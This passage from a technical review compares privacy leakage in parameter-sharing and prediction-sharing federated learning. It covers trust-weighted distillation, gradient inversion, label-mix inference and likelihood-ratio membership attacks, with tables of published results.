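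The method also assumes that participants are honest. Because trust depends on similarity across the whole shared set, a dishonest participant could agree with the others on most examples, receive a normal weight, and lie about the few it cares about. Fan and colleagues argue that honest participants' private data would pull their models away from a harmful consensus. The paper's experiments include mislabeled data but don't test a deliberate attack of this kind.

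### Accuracy with good and bad participants

For their main tests, Fan and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten participants with a label skew of alpha = 1. They also used photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion from six hospitals. In a second set of runs, they flipped all the training labels of two participants. Everyone trained alone for five rounds before the exchange began, and $\lambda$ was 0.5 from then on. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. For the lesions, this is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so guessing would give 12.5%. The rows for the flipped-label runs count only the participants with correct labels.

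| Data | Alone | Best of four parameter-sharing methods | Predictions, equal weights | Predictions, fixed trust | Predictions, updated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Skin lesions | 24.8 | 27.9 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 47.0 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100, flipped labels | 17.1 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
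| Skin lesions, flipped labels | 21.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 |

Most of the gain comes from exchanging predictions, however they are weighted. With good data, updated trust weights were no better than equal weights on the two CIFAR sets and 0.1 points better on the lesion set. When two participants had flipped labels, updated weights were 1.2 to 2.2 points better than equal weights. As intended, those two participants received the least trust in total. But they were a minority, and nearly everyone else had correct labels to compare with. A majority with the same error would be a harder test. Flipped labels also break the theorem's condition that the participants' data must not conflict, so the proof doesn't cover these runs.

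Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on the shared set, so the comparison with parameter sharing is less favourable to prediction sharing than it looks. The participants who exchanged predictions had already trained on those images, though without the correct labels, while federated averaging doesn't use a shared set. The results don't show how well the models would do on new images.

In another test, half of the participants had only a simple linear model. The participants' predictions might never fully agree, since a linear model can't fit everything. The trust rule still beat both equal weights and training alone. Participants with weak models trusted those with strong models more than the reverse, as the method requires.

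### Passing predictions between neighbours

Sending predictions directly to every other learner increases traffic. If ten hospitals each send 15,000 numbers to the other nine, they transmit 1.35 million numbers per round. With a server, uploads and downloads would total 300,000. Phones and sensors may also have only a few nearby devices within reach.

Bistritz, Mann and Bambos (2020), in *Distributed Distillation for On-Device Learning*, had already designed a method for such networks. For each example $x$ of the shared set, device $i$ keeps a running estimate $z_i(x)$ of the average prediction in the whole network. In every step, all devices pick the same small random batch of shared examples and send their estimates for it to their neighbours. Each device trains its model on some private data while also pulling its predictions towards its estimates. It then updates those estimates:

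$$z_i^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j(x) + c\,\bigl(s_i(x) - z_i(x)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the device itself and its neighbours, $s_i(x)$ is the soft label from its own model, and $c$ is a small number that shrinks over time. Knowledge passes from neighbour to neighbour, so a device can learn from one it never contacts. The weights are fixed in advance and doubly stochastic, meaning that the weights a device gives sum to one, as do the weights it receives. Every device therefore has the same influence in the long run, and the method cannot reduce the influence of a bad participant.

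Bistritz and colleagues prove that training converges on every device if messages can get from any device to any other and the models are mathematically smooth. Convergence here means that the gradient of each device's combined loss goes to zero with probability 1. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens or guarantee good accuracy. In a simulation with 16 devices, each with at most three neighbours, the method reached 95.8% accuracy on handwritten digits with 46 times less communication than sharing weights. In another comparison, its accuracy was 8 points lower than with weight sharing. When eight devices used two or four different network designs, it did better than weight sharing, which had to run separately within each group of devices with the same design.

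In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer of the submitted version found it hard to judge a method for networks from tests with only eight devices. The final paper uses 16, which is still few. In the digit test, each device held a random, equal part of the private data, which makes agreement much easier than it would be if labels were strongly skewed across devices.

### Sending small models around a ring

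Both methods need a shared set, which can be hard to find for medical images. *Decentralized Federated Distillation with Protected Pruned Models in Few Global Epochs* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Ring-Distill, that doesn't need one. Each participant trains a model on its private data, then makes a smaller "proxy" by setting some of the model's weights to zero (half of them in most tests). It sends the proxy to the next participant in a ring. The receiver runs the proxy on its own private data, trains its model to match the outputs, and passes the proxy on in the next round. With ten participants, every proxy has reached everyone after about ten rounds.

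The receiver also keeps a few earlier proxies and learns from their average output. Storing five proxies instead of one raised average accuracy by about 4 to 7 points, because models with only one tended to forget what they had learned from earlier ones.

Ring-Distill uses distillation, but each participant sends out model parameters, so it is a form of parameter sharing. Xiao and colleagues try to make these parameters safer by choosing which weights to remove. During pruning, they train a membership inference attack against the proxy and adjust which weights they remove so that the attack fails but the proxy stays accurate. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of a membership attack from 67.4% to 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of an attack that infers the gender of people in the training photographs fell from about 76% to under 51%.

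These results are encouraging but don't rule out stronger attacks. The test attack resembles the one used in pruning, since both use the model's output and the correct label. Average accuracy can also hide a serious risk to a few members. On clothing images, one proxy lowered the attack's accuracy to 41.8%, which is no better protection than 50%, because in a balanced test, reversing the attack's answers would make it right 58.2% of the time.

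Xiao and colleagues also compared Ring-Distill with CMFD, a method without a server in which participants exchange logits on a shared set. With ten participants and a mix of network designs, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.1% when participants trained alone, 70.5% with CMFD and 72.5% with Ring-Distill. On photographs of faces, the figures were 67.9%, 72.1% and 72.6%. The two methods needed similarly little communication. Dropping the shared set therefore did not reduce accuracy in these tests. It is unknown whether dropping it helped privacy, because Xiao and colleagues ran their attacks only on models and not on CMFD's logits.

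### Participants with different information about the same cases

In all these methods, participants have different examples but the same kind of data. Hospitals may also hold different data about the same patients, such as CT scans at one and doctors' notes at another. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, study two parties in this position. For each case, the parties take turns announcing a numerical prediction, which each can revise after hearing the other's. After the last turn, both learn the true answer and use it to improve on later cases. They don't use a shared set, because they predict the cases themselves, and they have to repeat the conversation for every new case.

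The aim is to predict as well as a model that could see both parties' data, and the parties can agree on a prediction without achieving this. Suppose each party sees one random bit, and the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each party can only give a 50% chance that the answer is 1. Their predictions agree immediately, so they learn nothing from each other, even though the two bits together determine the answer.

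Collina and colleagues rule out such cases with a "weak learning" condition. If some model with access to all the data beats the best constant guess in squared error, at least one party must have a model that also beats it, even if only slightly. The two-bit example fails the condition, but linear models with bounded coefficients satisfy it. Under this condition, suitable learning rules bring the final predictions close to those of the best joint model.

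Several turns can be necessary even with linear models. Suppose one party's number is noise, the other's is the answer plus that same noise, and the noise is unrelated to the answer. The first party initially has nothing useful to announce, so no combination of the two opening predictions can recover the answer. Once the second party has announced its prediction, the first can learn that, among cases with the same announcement, a higher number of its own means a lower answer, and it can correct the prediction accordingly. For linear models and idealised learners, the bound on the remaining error falls with the sixth root of the number of turns, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many turns.

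In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), Kearns, Roth and Ryu extend the idea to larger networks, where information flows in one direction. Each learner uses the predictions it receives as extra inputs to its model, instead of averaging them as DeGroot did. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, 2026) considers linear learners that each see one feature. If each learner receives predictions from only one other, no chain of any length can guarantee the accuracy of the best joint model when there are three or more features. If each receives predictions from two others, a suitable network of limited depth always achieves that accuracy.

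### Who sees the predictions

A server could see every participant's separate predictions, but in Fan and colleagues' serverless method, every participant can see them. With ten hospitals, the other nine receive each hospital's soft labels for the whole shared set in every round. If a server averaged the labels, the other hospitals would see only the average. A hospital that trusts its competitors less than it trusts a neutral operator is therefore worse off without the server.

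Using the same shared set in every round prevents anyone from picking new, more revealing examples later. But participants may supply the set themselves, as in the skin-lesion test, where each hospital contributed 50 of its own images. A curious hospital could have included images chosen to test what the others had trained on. Contributing images also exposes private data to everyone else.

Trust weights rule out secure aggregation because each participant has to compare its own predictions with everyone else's. The robust mean in Cronus also rules it out. Equal weights are compatible with secure aggregation, and encrypted schemes also exist for exchanges between peers. According to the accuracy table, equal weights would have lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

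Distributed distillation appears more private because neighbours receive running estimates that mix many devices' predictions, but a neighbour can sometimes undo the mixing. Say device A has B as its only neighbour, both weights are 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1. For one example and one class, A's estimate is 0.60, B's is 0.40, and A's model predicts 0.90. A's new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.53. B can recover A's prediction of exactly 0.90 by subtracting the average of 0.50, dividing the remaining 0.03 by 0.1 and adding 0.60. Rounding the messages would make the result approximate, and B would need more information if A had other neighbours whose estimates B couldn't see.

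When two parties hold different data about the same patients, each prediction they share is about a real patient instead of a public example. Both parties must know which patient the prediction is about, so each learns that the other has a record of that person. If a party computes its prediction from a single number using a known linear formula, the other party can recover that number from the prediction.

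Collina and colleagues cite legal limits on data sharing as a motive for their work, but they don't measure what the exchanged messages reveal. Bistritz and colleagues promise only "a basic level of privacy" and report no attacks on their method, although Abourayya and colleagues later measured its leakage. Fan and colleagues argue that predictions on a shared set are less sensitive than weights or gradients, but acknowledge that these predictions can leak private information. They plot how accuracy rises with more rounds and note that each round discloses more, but they don't measure how much.

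## What keeping the parameters private protects

The usual privacy argument for prediction sharing rests on two correct points. If nobody receives a participant's weights or gradients, nobody can run an attack that needs them. And since a participant computes its predictions from its weights, the predictions can't reveal anything that the weights wouldn't. But these points don't establish how much the predictions reveal, and parameter sharing can use secure aggregation, a protection that ordinary prediction sharing lacks.

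### Rebuilding training data from gradients

Prediction sharing's clearest benefit is that it stops gradient inversion, an attack that rebuilds training examples from the gradients they produced. Suppose a hospital computes a gradient from one scan and sends it to the server. The server knows the network and its current weights, because it sent them out itself. It can then proceed as follows:

1. It starts with an image of random noise and a guessed label.
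2. It computes the gradient that this image would have produced.
3. It measures how far that gradient is from the one the hospital sent.
4. It changes the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, then returns to step 2.

If the hospital's scan is $x^*$ with label $y^*$, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the server is looking for

$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\bigl(\nabla L(x,y),\ \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\bigr)$$

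where $d$ is a measure of distance. As *DRAUN* (2025) recounts, Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack with the ordinary distance between two vectors. Geiping and colleagues compared the gradients' directions instead and added a penalty for noisy images. Yin and colleagues then showed that the server can often calculate the labels directly.

For some networks the server can skip the search. Take a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. One neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is an adjustable constant called the bias. If $c$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

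$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

Dividing the values the hospital sends for the weights by the value it sends for the bias gives $x$, the scan itself. For example, if the scan has two pixels of 0.2 and 0.7 and $c = -0.5$, the hospital sends −0.10 and −0.35 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing −0.10 and −0.35 by −0.5 gives 0.2 and 0.7.

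A gradient from a batch of scans is harder to invert because it sums the scans' contributions, so the division works only at a neuron that a single scan activated. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extended the attack to neurons that several examples activated. Once the server has recovered one example, it subtracts that example's share of the gradient. This leaves other neurons with only one example each, so the server can recover those examples next. A server that only observed the training recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single gradient. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 records from a table.

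Modern image networks are much more resistant. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran the search version against five of them. They made the attack easier by giving the attacker the correct label and the gradient of just one photograph. Even so, the attack produced an image with recognisable structure from only one network, and almost pure noise from two. The two papers don't contradict each other, because image networks usually begin by applying small filters all over the picture, which prevents the simple division from returning the whole image. Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who have a good model of what the private images look like, and warn that these can be considerably stronger.

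Tabular hospital records are probably more exposed than scans, because networks for such data often have a fully connected first layer. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tabular data to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Other work has applied gradient inversion to text and to updates collected over many rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

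Gradient inversion can't work from predictions alone, because the server needs the weights for step 2 and the private scan's gradient for step 3, and prediction sharing gives it neither. The server could search for an image that produces the same predictions as a shared scan, but at best it would find that shared scan, which it already has. The private scans influence the predictions only through training. In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) used a different attack to rebuild recognisable faces from predictions, but the results were typical pictures of each person, and they consider exact copies of the private photographs still hard to get.

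### Methods that distil but still send parameters

A method can use distillation without keeping the parameters private. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduces FedDF, in which participants send their weights to the server, as in federated averaging. The server runs all the models on unlabeled examples, averages their logits and trains one model to match the average. When participants held very different mixes of photographs (alpha = 0.1), FedDF reached 75% accuracy in 39 rounds of training, while federated averaging needed 325.

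FedBE also starts from the participants' weights. According to *Bayesian Federated Learning* (2023), the server fits a probability distribution to the weights and draws new models from it. These models label a set of unlabeled examples, and the server trains the final model on those examples.

Lin and colleagues say that FedDF reduces privacy risk only as much as ordinary federated learning does, and Abourayya and colleagues make the same point about both methods. FedDF can protect privacy less than federated averaging because its server has to run each participant's model separately. This rules out secure aggregation, which federated averaging can use.

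### What else the server doesn't see

In prediction sharing, the server also doesn't receive the network's design, its internal activations (the values its inner layers compute) or its predictions on inputs outside the shared set.

Hiding the activations seems to protect little against membership inference. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) attacked a trained image network and identified members of its training set with 74.6% accuracy from its final output alone. The accuracy was the same when they also used the outputs of the two preceding layers. They explain that earlier layers extract simpler features, which are less specific to the training data.

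A network's design is secret only if participants choose their own designs and don't disclose them. In many projects, everyone uses the same design. Shi and colleagues assumed that the server can't see the design, but in their tests the imitation models had the same design as the participant's network.

Limiting the server to predictions on the shared set is more valuable. Someone with the weights can run the model on any patient's record and check for unusually high confidence, which suggests that the record was in the training data. A server with only the predictions can't do this unless the record is in the shared set. But a server that chooses the shared examples can add the record itself, as in the attack by Shi and colleagues.

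### Why predictions can't reveal more than the weights

Let $W$ be the weights of one trained model, $X^*$ the shared set and $P = f_W(X^*)$ the model's predictions on it. Anyone who has the weights, the network design and the shared set can compute $P$ and then carry out any attack that works on the predictions. The best attack on the weights is therefore at least as good as the best attack on the predictions.

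Information theory expresses this as an inequality. If $D$ is the private data and $I(D;P)$ measures how much knowing $P$ reduces uncertainty about $D$, then

$$I(D;P) \le I(D;W)$$

The inequality requires both observers to have the same background knowledge. It holds over any number of rounds, as long as one observer sees the weights every time the other sees the predictions. It also holds if the server picks the shared examples, since an observer with the weights can run the model on any example.

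Nasr and colleagues measured the difference for membership inference by attacking the same trained models in two ways. One attack used a model's prediction for the target record, and the other used the weights to compute the record's gradient. The table gives each attack's accuracy in percent.

| Data | Network | From predictions | From gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 74.2 | 75.1 |
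| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Texas hospital stays | Fully connected | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Shopping records | Fully connected | 67.6 | 73.4 |

Access to the weights helped every time, but by less than 7 points. (The paper's introduction gives 54.5% instead of 67.7% for predictions from DenseNet, which would make that gap about 20 points.) In the first row, the attack did nearly as well with the predictions alone as with the weights. A server without the prediction for the record itself would presumably do worse.

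Takahashi and colleagues prove a related inequality, that a gradient carries at least as much information about an input as the model's output for that input does. But their proof concerns the output for a private image, and participants in prediction sharing never send that output. The argument from $W$ and $P$ fits prediction sharing better.

That argument is also limited, because it compares the weights and predictions of one model, while the two schemes train different models. In federated averaging, each participant restarts from the average in every round, which reduces what its model retains about its own data. When Nasr and colleagues had the server stop passing the other participants' updates to one participant, the accuracy of the attack on that participant rose from 85.1% to 89.0%. Prediction sharing never averages the participants' weights. The consensus labels still make the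 models more alike, but a hospital's model could retain more about its patients than an averaged one would. Its predictions might then reveal more than its weights would under federated averaging.

### How much a small message can hold

Predictions are often much smaller than weights, but they can still be large enough to encode whose records were in the training data. Naming one of ten classes takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so hard labels for 10,000 shared examples can carry up to about 33,000 bits in each round. Stating whether each of 1,000 patients had a record in the training data takes only 1,000 bits.

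The real capacity is smaller if the server can predict most of the labels. If the server has the correct answers and the model is right 90% of the time, only the model's mistakes give it new information, and the limit falls to about 7,900 bits. That is still almost eight times what the membership list needs, and one bit is enough to record whether a single patient is on the list.

These figures are upper limits. Training doesn't encode membership in the labels efficiently, and much of the information in them is harmless, such as which shared scans are difficult for the model to classify. The limits are more useful for ruling out what the labels could reveal. An uncompressed colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 98,000 bits, so one round of hard labels can't contain an exact copy. Soft labels for the same examples, at 32 bits per number, take 3.2 million bits, enough for 32 such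 photographs.

### When the server sees only a sum

So far the comparison has assumed that the server sees each participant's message. With secure aggregation, a server in parameter sharing sees only the sum of the weights, while in ordinary prediction sharing it sees every hospital's own predictions. The inequality above doesn't apply here, because the server can't compute one hospital's predictions from the average weights of ten. Either scheme could leak more about a particular hospital.

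Sums of parameters can still leak information about the training data. Nasr and colleagues had one participant attack the others using only the averaged weights. It could tell whether a record was in the others' training data with 89.0% accuracy when there were two participants and 67.2% when there were five. With only two, each can subtract its own weights from the average to recover the other's. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) inferred from averaged models that a certain person appeared in the training photographs, although the models were trained for a different task. Their attacks on images weakened with more than about a dozen participants, but they could still identify many review authors with 30.

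Gradient inversion may also still work when the server sees only the average of the hospitals' gradients. If ten hospitals each compute a gradient on 12 scans from the same weights, the average equals the gradient of one batch of 120 scans. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of a batch that size when the network had a suitable first layer. The server might therefore recover scans, though not which hospital each one came from.

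Prediction sharing can use secure aggregation too, if the server's rule for combining predictions requires only sums:

| Rule | What the server needs | Works with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logits (FedMD) | Sum of the logits | Yes |
| Average with weights fixed in advance | Sum, after each participant multiplies its logits by its weight | Yes |
| Sharpened average (DS-FL) | Sum of the probabilities | Yes |
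| Majority vote (FedCT) | Number of votes for each class | Yes |
| Robust mean (Cronus) | Each participant's predictions | No |
| Trust based on similarity | Each participant's predictions | No |

DS-FL's server can work from the sum of the participants' predictions alone, because it sharpens only their average. A majority vote also needs only sums. Each participant sends a 1 for its chosen class and a 0 for every other class, and the sums are the vote counts. These counts can still reveal individual votes. If all ten hospitals vote "tumour", anyone who sees the total knows how each one voted.

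Shi and colleagues designed attacks in which the server starts from one participant's separate predictions. Secure aggregation would stop these attacks, but it would also make it harder to find a participant that sends bad predictions.

### Attack results from different studies

Shi and colleagues collected published attack results for both schemes. For parameter sharing, they quote membership inference accuracies of 92.1% for an attacking server and 76.3% for an attacking participant, both from Nasr and colleagues. For prediction sharing, they quote 67.0% and up to 75% for attacking participants, from two other papers. They conclude that the risk in prediction sharing appears less severe but is still significant.

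Much of the gap between 92.1% and 67% comes from comparing different attackers. The server that reached 92.1% isolated one participant and changed the model before sending it, to increase the model's error on the records it was targeting. If the participant had such a record, its training quickly reduced the error again, which revealed that it had the record. An honest-but-curious server would not do this. The table adds the results for attackers who only observed and the best accuracy of Shi and colleagues' own server attack.

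| Scheme | Attacker | Data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Server, interfering | CIFAR-100 | 92.1 |
| Parameter sharing | Server, observing | CIFAR-100 | 85.1 |
| Parameter sharing | Participant, interfering | CIFAR-100 | 76.3 |
| Parameter sharing | Participant, observing | CIFAR-100 | 73.1 |
| Prediction sharing | Participant, two papers | CIFAR-100 | 67.0 and up to 75 |
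| Prediction sharing | Server, choosing the shared examples | CIFAR-10 | up to 82.0 |

Servers are more successful attackers than participants under both schemes, and the schemes differ little for the same kind of attacker. With a different network, DenseNet, the observing server in parameter sharing reached 79.2%, below the 82.0% for prediction sharing.

Even these rows aren't a controlled comparison, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are different tasks and the attackers had different knowledge. In Nasr and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the attacker trained its attack on 15,000 known members, while Shi and colleagues' server knew none. The accuracy of Nasr and colleagues' server also fell from 85.1% to 57.4% when it observed five early passes over the data instead of five late ones.

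Shi and colleagues make a similar comparison for attacks that infer a participant's mix of classes. They quote a divergence from the true mix of 0.01 for parameter sharing and 0.02 for prediction sharing, where 0 would be a perfect inference. The 0.02 comes from FedMD with little label skew. DS-FL and Cronus, which also share predictions, scored 0.01 in the same test, so they found no general advantage for prediction sharing on this measure. Abourayya and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by attacking weights, soft labels and hard labels under the same conditions.

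Takahashi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison for rebuilding images, in their appendices. They attacked federated averaging with gradient inversion and FedMD with their own method, using three collections of face photographs and ten participants. An attack succeeded if the rebuilt face was more like the right person's average private picture than anyone else's average private picture or any average public picture. The table gives the success rates in percent.

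| Photographs | From gradients | From logits | From logits, with a prior image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (public photos masked) | 85.5 | 76.5 | up to 100 |
| LAG (public photos from youth) | 98.5 | 65.5 | up to 63.5 |
| FaceScrub (public photos blurred) | 95.0 | 70.0 | up to 75.0 |

When the attack on logits had no prior image, gradient inversion gave better results on all three collections, by 9 to 33 points. The prior image in the last column is the attacker's rough guess at a face, made for example by digitally removing the mask from a public photograph of the same person. Where that guess was good, as with the masked faces, the attack on logits did better than gradient inversion, which had no such image. Gradient inversion had a different advantage, because it had to know in advance how many people each participant's data contained.

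## Inferring a participant's label mix and training records

A server that receives a hospital's predictions on the shared scans can try to infer the mix of diagnoses in the hospital's training data and whether a particular patient's scan is in that data. Shi and colleagues designed attacks for both and tried them on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, which published the work, lists its results as reproduced.

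### Why mistakes lean towards common classes

Let $p_c$ be the share of class $c$ in a hospital's training data, and $g(x \mid c)$ the probability of seeing scan $x$ among scans of that class. A classifier trained with cross-entropy approximates

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p_c\, g(x \mid c)}{\sum_j p_j\, g(x \mid j)}$$

If a scan clearly shows a tumour, $g$ is so much larger for "tumour" than for the other classes that the shares hardly affect the prediction. If the scan fits "tumour" and "cyst" equally well, the prediction depends on the shares. A hospital that trained on three times as many tumours as cysts would then give 75% to "tumour" and 25% to "cyst", and a hospital with the opposite mix would give the reverse percentages.

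Shi and colleagues checked this by training a network on a part of CIFAR-10 in which cats and trucks were overrepresented. On 500 new photographs of horses, it gave "horse" an average probability of 57%, "cat" 22% and "truck" 7%. The other seven classes each averaged less. The truck figure is the clearer sign of the training mix, because horses may look a little like cats but don't look like trucks. Shi and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely. But the formula gives the same bias toward overrepresented classes without overfitting, so measures against overfitting may not remove it.

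### Estimating the label mix

To estimate a hospital's label mix, the server picks the same number of shared examples from every class and averages the hospital's probabilities over all of them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))$$

Here $D$ is the balanced selection and $z(x)$ stands for the hospital's logits. Because the examples are balanced, a surplus of one class in the average must come from the model. In an invented case, the model's average predictions might look like this:

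| Shared scans | Tumour | Cyst | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a tumour | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Showing a cyst | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Healthy | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average of all | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The server would estimate that about 47% of the hospital's scans show tumours. The true share is probably higher, because every correct prediction moves the average towards 0.33. A model that was always right and fully confident would average 0.33 for each class, whatever it had trained on. The estimate therefore depends on the model's errors and uncertainty, and it tends to understate how uneven the mix is. In the examples that Shi and colleagues plot, the estimates ranked the classes correctly even where the proportions were off.

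They repeated the estimate in ten rounds and averaged the results. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true mixes, where zero is a perfect estimate. The last column gives the divergence for randomly generated mixes.

| Private data | Shared set | Alpha | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
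| | | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| | | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| | | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| | | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.59 |
| Shopping records | Shopping records | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| | | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| | | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

For DS-FL on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 1, the divergence was 0.10, against 0.66 for random guessing. The estimated shares were wrong by about 3 percentage points on average, and the worst error for any class was about 10 points. For random mixes, the average error was 8 points and the worst was 20.

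Random mixes are an easy baseline to beat, though, because an attacker who knew nothing would more sensibly assume that all classes are equally common. For mixes drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, that assumption gives an average divergence of about 0.5 at alpha = 1 and only 0.05 at alpha = 10. The attack is still clearly better at alpha = 1, but at alpha = 10 it gains much less, and it gains nothing when CIFAR-100 is the shared set.

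The server learns the most about participants with unusual label mixes, such as a specialist clinic, even though its estimates for them are less exact. Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on more even mixes because its error is smallest there, but the server has little to discover about an even mix.

FedMD leaked less than the other designs when its shared set came from CIFAR-10. Its participants first train on the labeled shared set, which makes their models fit the private data less closely. With CIFAR-100 as the shared set, most of that advantage disappeared. The estimates were about equally good in every round, so a server doesn't need to observe many rounds.

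Parameter sharing reveals missing classes more exactly than prediction sharing does. The attack in *Decaf* (2024) uses a participant's gradients, and in tests it correctly identified every class the participant didn't have. With shared predictions, the average softmax probability for a class never reaches zero, so a low value can mean the class is either rare or absent.

### What a hospital's label mix discloses

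*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that estimates how many of a hospital's patients had tumours and how many had normal scans. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a dishonest healthcare institution could use such estimates to find out how common a disease is, stockpile the medicines for it and manipulate their prices. One hospital's training mix would not be enough for this, because hospitals often select scans for training, and the selection may not match their patients. It is easier to imagine a competitor learning which treatments a hospital specialises in.

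The attack gives proportions, and the server needs the size of the participant's training set to turn them into patient counts. In federated averaging, the server normally knows this size because it uses it to weight each participant. A plain average of predictions doesn't require the size, and prediction sharing doesn't give the server the gradients from which Ma and colleagues estimate it.

A label mix rarely reveals anything about one patient, but it can help with a membership attack because the server can use it to identify participants with similar data.

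### Comparing a record with reference models

The likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, is one of the attacks that compare a model with imitation models, or reference models, trained with and without the suspected record. The attacker notes the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the record's correct label and converts it into a score,

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

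because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. Fitting one curve to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't, the attacker computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\phi_{\text{target}}$ is the attacked model's score and $\mathcal N$ the height of each curve at that score. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the record.

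By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at the same false positive rate than one based on this ratio, as *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains. This guarantee requires the attacker to know both curves exactly, which it never does. Early attacks applied one threshold to all records. In practice, much of the gain comes from setting a separate threshold for each record, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes greatly improves the results. Carlini and colleagues report that their attack is ten times more powerful than earlier ones at low false positive rates.

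Training new models with every suspected record is expensive. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes the cheaper "offline" version, which uses only models that never had the record. It measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

$$\lambda = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{\text{target}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)$$

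Suppose a hospital's model assigns a probability of 0.99, which is a score of 4.6, to the correct label for each of two scans. For the first scan, the reference models' scores average 1.4 (a probability of about 0.80) with a standard deviation of 1. Fewer than one non-member in a thousand would reach 4.6, so $\lambda$ is above 0.999. For the second scan, the reference models' scores also average 4.6, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. Only the first result suggests membership, even though the hospital's model is equally confident about both scans.

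### Finding suitable reference models

The reference models must resemble the target model in everything except the suspected record, or the comparison will also reflect other differences between them. The attacker normally trains them on data similar to the target's, and pre-2025 attacks on prediction sharing were designed for attackers who had such data.

Shi and colleagues review three of these attacks. In FD-Leaks (2022), a dishonest participant uses its own model as the reference. It knows which records that model trained on, so it can train a classifier to recognise training records from a model's outputs, then apply the classifier to other participants' predictions. This requires no extra data, but the participant's own data must resemble the victim's. In MIA-FedDL (2023), the attacker is also a participant but needs additional data that resembles the victim's.

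A server or a participant can also run the attack in *GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024), which compares gradients. In an active version, GradDrift, the attacker also modifies the target model to draw out more information. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67% against one form of federated distillation and 79% against another. On CIFAR-100, MIA-FedDL reached 67% and FD-Leaks up to 75%. All of these figures are average accuracies, not true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

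Label skew makes it hard to get data resembling the target's. The server doesn't know a hospital's exact mix, and the shared scans may lack the labels needed to train ordinary reference models. When Shi and colleagues trained reference models on data with a different mix, the gap between the models' predictions and the target's no longer separated members from non-members. They therefore designed two versions of the offline attack that don't need a separate dataset resembling the target's.

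**Other participants as references.** In what they call Co-op LiRA, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the suspected record to the shared examples and collects all participants' predictions for it.
2. It estimates every participant's label mix.
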